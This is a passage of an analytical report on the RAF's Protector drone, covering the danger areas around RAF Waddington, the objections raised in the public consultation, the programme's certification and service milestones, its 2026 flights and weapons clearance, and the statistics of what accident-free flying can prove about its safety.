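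The ministry compared doing nothing with six designs for the lower airspace and two for the airspace above. It had already rejected new controlled airspace and zones where every aircraft must carry a radio or transponder, because Protector and the display team could not follow the normal rules of the air there. The CAA turned down the ministry's first submission on the options in January 2022, partly because the ministry had not defined the do-nothing option, narrowed down the options or forecast traffic. The CAA passed a revised version that April.

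The ministry's final design has two parts:

- The low area is a cylinder with a radius of five nautical miles around Waddington, from the ground to about 10,500 feet. Protector and the Red Arrows both use it.
- The medium area is an 18 by 13 nautical mile rectangle above it, up to about 19,500 feet. Only Protector uses it, on its way to and from controlled airspace.

Protector would need about ten minutes to cross the low area in each direction, but the ministry wanted both areas active for the whole sortie in case the aircraft had to come back early. On a 12-hour training flight, Protector would spend about 20 minutes in the low area, less than 3% of the time the area was active. Other pilots could ask Waddington's controllers for permission to cross, and the ministry would deactivate the airspace if no controller was available.

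The CAA published its approval in October 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Decision Log* describes the danger areas as an appropriate and proportionate way to keep Protector away from other traffic, and as no larger than they had to be. It recommends approval on these main conditions:

- The areas can appear on charts, but the ministry cannot activate them until it has signed agreements with the other organisations affected.
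- The ministry must set out its plans for withdrawing EG R313.
- It cannot activate EG R313 and the low area at the same time except in extremis and with the CAA's written permission.

The CAA was stricter than the Ministry of Defence about crossings. The ministry had written in its appraisal that Protector's presence would not prevent others from using the airspace, because controllers could coordinate them. The CAA ruled that, for the time being, controllers must refuse requests to cross a danger area while Protector is operating in it. A light aircraft can still cross while Protector is away on a long sortie, but has to wait or go around when Protector is taking off or landing.

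### What other airspace users and residents objected to

The Ministry of Defence's 12-week consultation in 2022 drew 106 responses, with 57 opposing the proposal and 41 supporting it. Several objections repeated text that Drone Wars UK had suggested to its readers, so the totals are a poor guide to local opinion. The arguments are more useful, and the ministry answered them one by one in *ACP-2019-18 Stage 3D Categorisation of Responses*.

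The chief instructor of York Gliding Centre supported using temporary danger areas to keep Protector apart from gliders, but objected that a glider pilot would not know on take-off whether to avoid Waddington or Scampton, because gliding depends on the weather and the pilot can't predict when he will reach a given point. He asked for a recorded radio message giving the status of the airspace. The ministry replied that the Red Arrows would not need both areas on the same day. It refused to provide the recorded message because keeping it accurate would overload the controllers and create another safety risk. Instead, it directed pilots to two radio frequencies.

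A paraglider pilot wrote that the airspace change would make long cross-country flights "almost impossible" by closing a route from the Peak District to East Anglia. The Ministry of Defence answered that it had promised to use the airspace efficiently and that the objection did not affect the design. This is a weak answer for pilots who fly without a radio, since they cannot ask to cross. The ministry accepted in its submission that aircraft without radios would be the most affected.

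The chief instructor of Derbyshire Flying Centre feared that two areas would "seriously affect" the safety of light aircraft, and asked the ministry to keep non-essential flying above 5,000 feet and to group flying into fewer days. The ministry ruled the height limit outside the scope of the proposal and said grouping the flying would be hard to manage around the two users' training needs. Waddington's controllers did draft an agreement that would let Kesteven Model Flyers, who operate at the edge of the low area, continue.

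Residents were mostly worried about noise from the Red Arrows. A couple in Coleby, which is in line with the end of the runway, objected to remotely piloted aircraft passing overhead on take-off and landing. The ministry replied that Protector would have to meet the same safety standard as an equivalent crewed aircraft.

In *Public consultation on allowing armed drones to fly from RAF Waddington opened*, Drone Wars UK supplied text arguing that remotely piloted aircraft are "particularly prone to accident" on take-off and landing, that the RAF would fly before it had a properly tested detect and avoid system, and that Parliament and the public had not debated the change. Drone Wars UK also pointed out that flight in class A and C airspace was only a "working assumption". The ministry referred objectors to its safety information and ruled that the national debate and Protector's flights in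 class A and C airspace were outside the scope of the proposal.

NATS, which runs most of Britain's en-route air traffic control, also told the ministry that it had seen no evidence for the working assumption. It was most concerned about a band between about 19,500 and 24,500 feet over Lincolnshire, where military aircraft may fly without an air traffic service on weekdays even though the airspace is nominally class C. NATS dropped its objection after the ministry agreed on measures to keep aircraft inside the danger areas. It accepted that the wider safety argument should be dealt with elsewhere, but asked to review it before Protector entered service. The campaigners' criticism on this point was therefore sound, and the CAA's approval of the danger areas did not resolve it.

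### Where Protector can fly since certification

The Ministry of Defence's plan of April 2023 is still the clearest public description of Protector's permissions. The ministry expected the type certificate to provide assurance that Protector was airworthy and suitably equipped for class A and C airspace, under instrument flight rules and as military traffic only. A separate safety assessment would cover its integration with other traffic. The MAA would examine that assessment, but the RAF's Aviation Duty Holder, the senior officer responsible for the risk, would decide whether to accept it. The ministry has not published the assessment or a later list of permitted airspace classes. Drone Wars UK therefore went too far in describing the certified aircraft as "free to fly within UK airspace", if that includes class G.

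Protector still needs the danger areas because certification did not change the class G airspace around Waddington. It has since crossed Europe (sUAS News, *RAF Protector Makes First European Transit*, 2026) and flown operationally in UK airspace (Chapman, *Royal Navy tracks Russian warships as RAF Protector marks debut*, 2026), but its flights from Waddington still begin in class G. According to an undated notice from the BMFA, the model flyers' association, the low area is generally active on weekdays from 08:00 to 16:30. That is more than the three days a week the ministry first estimated for Protector, though the Red Arrows account for some of the use.

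The ministry has also asked for more segregated airspace. In the Civil Aviation Authority's *ACP 2024 028 Assessment Meeting Minutes* (2026), it described an "enduring requirement" for room to test and calibrate equipment at EG D207, the danger area over the Holbeach range on the Wash. The area is too small for the flight profiles the ministry needs. This request concerns special test flying and does not show that Protector needs segregated airspace for ordinary journeys.

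A full detect and avoid system could reduce the airspace that Protector closes to others. The Ministry of Defence suggested that Protector might then need segregation only up to 3,000 feet above the airfield, though the Red Arrows would still need the taller area and the change would require another Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) process. Civil rules for such systems are also unfinished. In its response to a consultation on detect and avoid, the CAA described its policy as entering a "concept test phase", with details of how operators can prove compliance still to come.

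## What service since 2025 has shown

When Protector entered service in June 2025, the RAF said that four aircraft were in the UK and six more were in the United States for test and evaluation. The ten aircraft that General Atomics had counted as delivered a month earlier therefore included those in America. 56 Squadron had led the trials, and the RAF planned more tests over the summer before Protector took over from Reaper.

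The RAF withdrew Reaper that September. *New Images Show RAF Protector RG1 Operating from Akrotiri* (Greet, 2026), published by The Aviationist, describes RAF Akrotiri on Cyprus as Protector's first known overseas base. Protector first flew local sorties there, which were visible on public flight-tracking websites, and then missions over the Middle East under Operation Shader, the British campaign against Islamic State. The Aviationist reported the deployment on 18 October and the first of these missions on 7 November. If those reports were prompt, several weeks passed between Reaper's retirement and Protector's first operational mission.

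### In service without initial operating capability

In March 2025, the Ministry of Defence told MPs that it expected to declare initial operating capability for Protector that year but had not set a date for full operating capability, according to the UK Defence Journal. On 30 January 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Protector had "yet to reach" initial operating capability, although it had already deployed and was providing useful surveillance. He gave no reason for the delay.

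The Conservative MP James Cartlidge then asked for the reason. In his reply of 11 February, Pollard withheld the definition of the milestone and its criteria, on the grounds that publishing them would harm the security and capability of the armed forces. He did name the areas in which the programme had to meet requirements, as the UK Defence Journal reported:

- growth in the number of personnel
- infrastructure and support contracts
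- crew training and competence in the role
- interoperability, meaning the ability to work with other forces and their systems

Pollard did not say which of these was late. Crews and infrastructure are the most likely, because the ministry named trained crews as the biggest risk to its schedule in 2019 and reported significant problems with infrastructure in 2024. A shortage of aircraft may also have contributed in 2025. Janes had reported that the first eight would support the milestone, but only four were in the UK that June. The RAF had nine by June 2026, so aircraft numbers no longer explain much of the delay.

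Protector could be certified, in service and deployed without reaching initial operating capability because each status depends on a separate decision. The MAA certifies the design, and could do so even if the RAF had no trained crews. Once the aircraft is accepted into service, the RAF can fly it within the limits of the Release to Service. Commanders can then send a few aircraft abroad with whichever crews are ready. Initial operating capability requires the whole force to be able to do a defined amount of work with its own people, buildings and support.

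Staffing is one reason a deployment is easier to achieve than the milestone. Protector's crew is a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. If crews work eight-hour shifts, keeping one aircraft in the air around the clock takes nine people a day, before allowing for leave, illness or training. The RAF could borrow instructors and test crews to fill the shifts for a short deployment, but if it did so for long, it would have nobody to train the next crews.

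The missed milestone shows that the programme was still late after certification, so the regulator cannot have been the only cause of delay. It is not evidence that the aircraft is unsafe. Because the ministry has withheld the criteria, it could relax them before declaring success without outsiders knowing.

It is not clear whether the ministry has declared the milestone since. Allison (2026), in *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone*, wrote in October that Protector had "achieved initial operating capability", but he mentioned this only in passing, gave no date and cited no announcement. No official declaration has been found, so the last firm evidence is Pollard's answers of early 2026.

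### The flights of 2026

In the second week of June 2026, Protector PR008 flew from Waddington to Akrotiri. It covered more than 2,000 nautical miles in about 13.5 hours, an average of roughly 150 knots, and crossed French, Italian, Maltese and Greek airspace. A press release carried by sUAS News called it the RAF's first Protector transit through European civilian airspace, so the Protectors already on Cyprus must have arrived some other way, perhaps as cargo.

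This flight adds more to the evidence than the short trip to RAF Marham in May 2025, because it entered foreign airspace, which a military aircraft needs permission to do. France, Italy and Greece belong to NATO, whose airworthiness code encourages members to accept each other's findings. Malta is not a member, so its authorities must have had other grounds for letting the aircraft in. The certificate probably helped in all four countries, but a government can also attach conditions to a single flight. The press release mentions no such conditions, and says only that Protector can fly alongside crewed aircraft under normal air traffic control procedures.

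The transit is good evidence that a crew in Lincolnshire can fly Protector under air traffic control for more than half a day and pass from one country's controllers to the next. It provides little evidence about detect and avoid, because controllers were separating Protector from other traffic, as they did on the flight to Marham.

Protector made its first operational flights in UK airspace in the autumn, when the Royal Navy was tracking three Russian ships. Chapman reported that it provided more than ten hours of surveillance over the English Channel. Singsit (2026), in *New RAF Protector drone tracks Russian warships*, referred to "sorties", so the ten hours may be the total for several flights.

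Protector's flight over the Channel was probably in the first half of October, based on the dates of the naval operations. *Russian spy ship caught monitoring NATO warships off UK coast* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Merlin helicopters watched the intelligence ship *Viktor Leonov* off the Outer Hebrides from 29 September to 8 October. The navy monitored the two ships that passed through the Channel, the *Neustrashimy* from 1 to 14 October and the *Aleksandr Shabalin* from 11 to 14 October.

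These flights show that the RAF can send Protector from Waddington on a real task near home, not only on demonstration or delivery flights. To reach the Channel, it had to cross or go around some of the busiest airspace in Europe. How much the flights show about sharing that airspace depends on their height. Above about 19,500 feet, Protector would have been in class C airspace, but lower down it could have entered class G, where the ministry's 2023 plan would have required segregation. It is not clear which class it used, although an aircraft with a powerful camera and radar has little reason to fly low to watch a ship.

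When Protector entered service, the Royal Air Force said it would be the first aircraft of its type able to fly in the UK "in all classes of airspace". The 2026 flights do not demonstrate this. The transit used controlled airspace, and nothing known about the Channel flights shows that Protector shared uncontrolled airspace with aircraft that were not talking to a controller. If the RAF regularly uses Protector for maritime surveillance, as Shephard suggests it might, the aircraft will build up hours over and around Britain much faster, but mostly in the same kind of airspace.

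### When the RAF could use its weapons

General Atomics completed weapons qualification on 18 June 2026 with a final test in Southern California. The programme covered the Paveway IV guided bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile, and ended six years of work by British and American government and industry teams, according to UK Defence Journal's *RAF Protector cleared to carry Paveway IV and Brimstone*. General Atomics said the tests met all the requirements for certifying safe carriage and release. This certification requires proof that the aircraft can carry the weapon without damage and that the weapon separates cleanly when the crew releases it.

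Trade publications disagreed about what the result meant. AIN's *General Atomics Adds More Weapons to MQ-9B SkyGuardian* (2026) described Protector as "fully cleared" to use both weapons, whereas Aviation Week's *RAF Protector Clears Weapons Qualification Hurdles* said the tests were "paving the way" for a strike role. Aviation Week's description was more accurate, at least for Brimstone. The British authorities still had to review the trial data, and Pollard did not tell Parliament until October that "operational clearances are now in place" for that missile, as Allison reported. The RAF therefore had permission to use Brimstone 3 about four months after the last test and about a year after it retired Reaper.

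Protector carried Paveway IV before qualification was complete. Greet found official photographs of a Protector at Akrotiri with one of the bombs under its wing, and the camera data dated them to April 2026. In *Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing* (2026), Greet suggested that the RAF had authorised the bomb early as an urgent operational requirement. This is a guess, but it is plausible because Reaper had already left service. Pollard's October answer covered only Brimstone because he was asked only about Brimstone. The photographs make it almost certain that the RAF had approved carrying Paveway IV by April, but they can't show whether crews had permission to drop it.

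### What accident-free flying can prove

Drone Wars UK responded to Protector's certificate by warning that large military drones "continue to tumble out of the skies" for a variety of reasons. This implies that past crashes are a better guide to Protector's safety than a regulator's paperwork. The RAF lost at least one Reaper, after a forced landing in Afghanistan in April 2008. The Indian Navy lost a leased MQ-9B on 18 September 2024, when its crew ditched it in the sea off Chennai after a technical failure they could not correct in flight.

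The usual reply is that the MQ-9B was built to a stricter code than Reaper. According to the press release about the June transit, General Atomics designed Protector from the outset for civil airspace. This is a good answer where the code addresses the cause of a crash. Lightning protection, anti-icing and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should all prevent some accidents that an older design would have had.

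Certification is a weaker answer for accidents with other causes. STANAG 4671 does not cover crew training, and a certificate cannot stop a pilot from misreading a display or a mechanic from fitting a part badly. Reaper's record is still relevant to those risks, particularly as the RAF is moving people from Reaper to Protector. The two losses do not settle the argument in Drone Wars UK's favour either, because comparing aircraft requires the number of accidents per flight hour, with the same kind of accident counted for each.

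The Indian Navy said the crew in the Chennai accident steered to a safe area over the sea and ditched under control. The RAF would regard such a loss as serious and expensive, but STANAG 4671 would probably class it as hazardous rather than catastrophic. It would then not count against the code's overall limit, though it would still appear in a list of wrecked aircraft.

If Protector flies N hours without a catastrophic failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate of such failures is about 3/N per flight hour. This assumes that catastrophic failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, so the probability of none in N hours is e^(−λN). The upper bound is the rate at which that probability is 5%, which gives λN = ln 20, or about 3.

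The table applies this to a fleet flying 16,000 hours a year, the pace assumed earlier for 16 aircraft.

| Hours without a catastrophic failure | Time needed | 95% upper bound on the rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 3 × 10^-3 |
| 16,000 | 1 year | 1.9 × 10^-4 |
| 100,000 | 6 years | 3 × 10^-5 |
| 300,000 | Nearly 19 years | 10^-5 |

The RAF would need about 300,000 flying hours without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate the overall limit of 10^-5 from service alone. If all 16 aircraft started flying at this pace in 2027, when the last is due, they would reach that total around 2046, but the ministry plans to retire them before then. The transit to Akrotiri and the reported surveillance over the Channel add up to about 24 hours, far too few to affect the calculation.

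MiGFlug's *Britain's New Drone Finally Gets Its Weapons*, a blog post by a company that sells flights in military jets, puts the RAF Reaper's total at over 173,000 flying hours in eighteen years, well short of 300,000. The source is weak, but even if the figure is right and Reaper had never had a catastrophic failure, the upper bound would be about 1.7 × 10^-5, so its entire British service would not have been long enough to demonstrate the limit.

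Aircraft that are safe enough can also fail this test. A design that only just meets 10^-5 has a 95% chance of at least one catastrophic failure within 300,000 hours, so it would usually fail the test. A design ten times safer would still have about a one in four chance of failing the test. After one such accident, the number of hours needed rises to roughly 474,000, or 30 years of flying at the assumed pace.

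Early service can expose a badly flawed aircraft, but it can't confirm that a good one meets the limit. If Protector's true rate were one catastrophic failure per 1,000 hours, 16 would be expected in the fleet's first full year, and a year without any would be strong evidence against so high a rate. To judge whether Protector meets the limit, the MAA has to rely mainly on the engineering evidence behind the certificate.

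Analysts could learn faster by combining the records of every country that flies the MQ-9B. If 100 aircraft each flew 1,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 300,000 hours in three years. This would work only if the operators shared their accident data and flew and maintained similar aircraft in similar ways. The RAF could also study faults that happen more often than crashes, such as lost data links, engine warnings and failed backup systems. A rise in these faults would reveal trouble long before an accident, and the figures would be more useful to the public than a statement that no aircraft has crashed.

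The hours also have to be flown in the relevant conditions. A thousand hours in class C airspace would be useful evidence about the engine and the data link, but would not prove that Protector can avoid gliders in class G.
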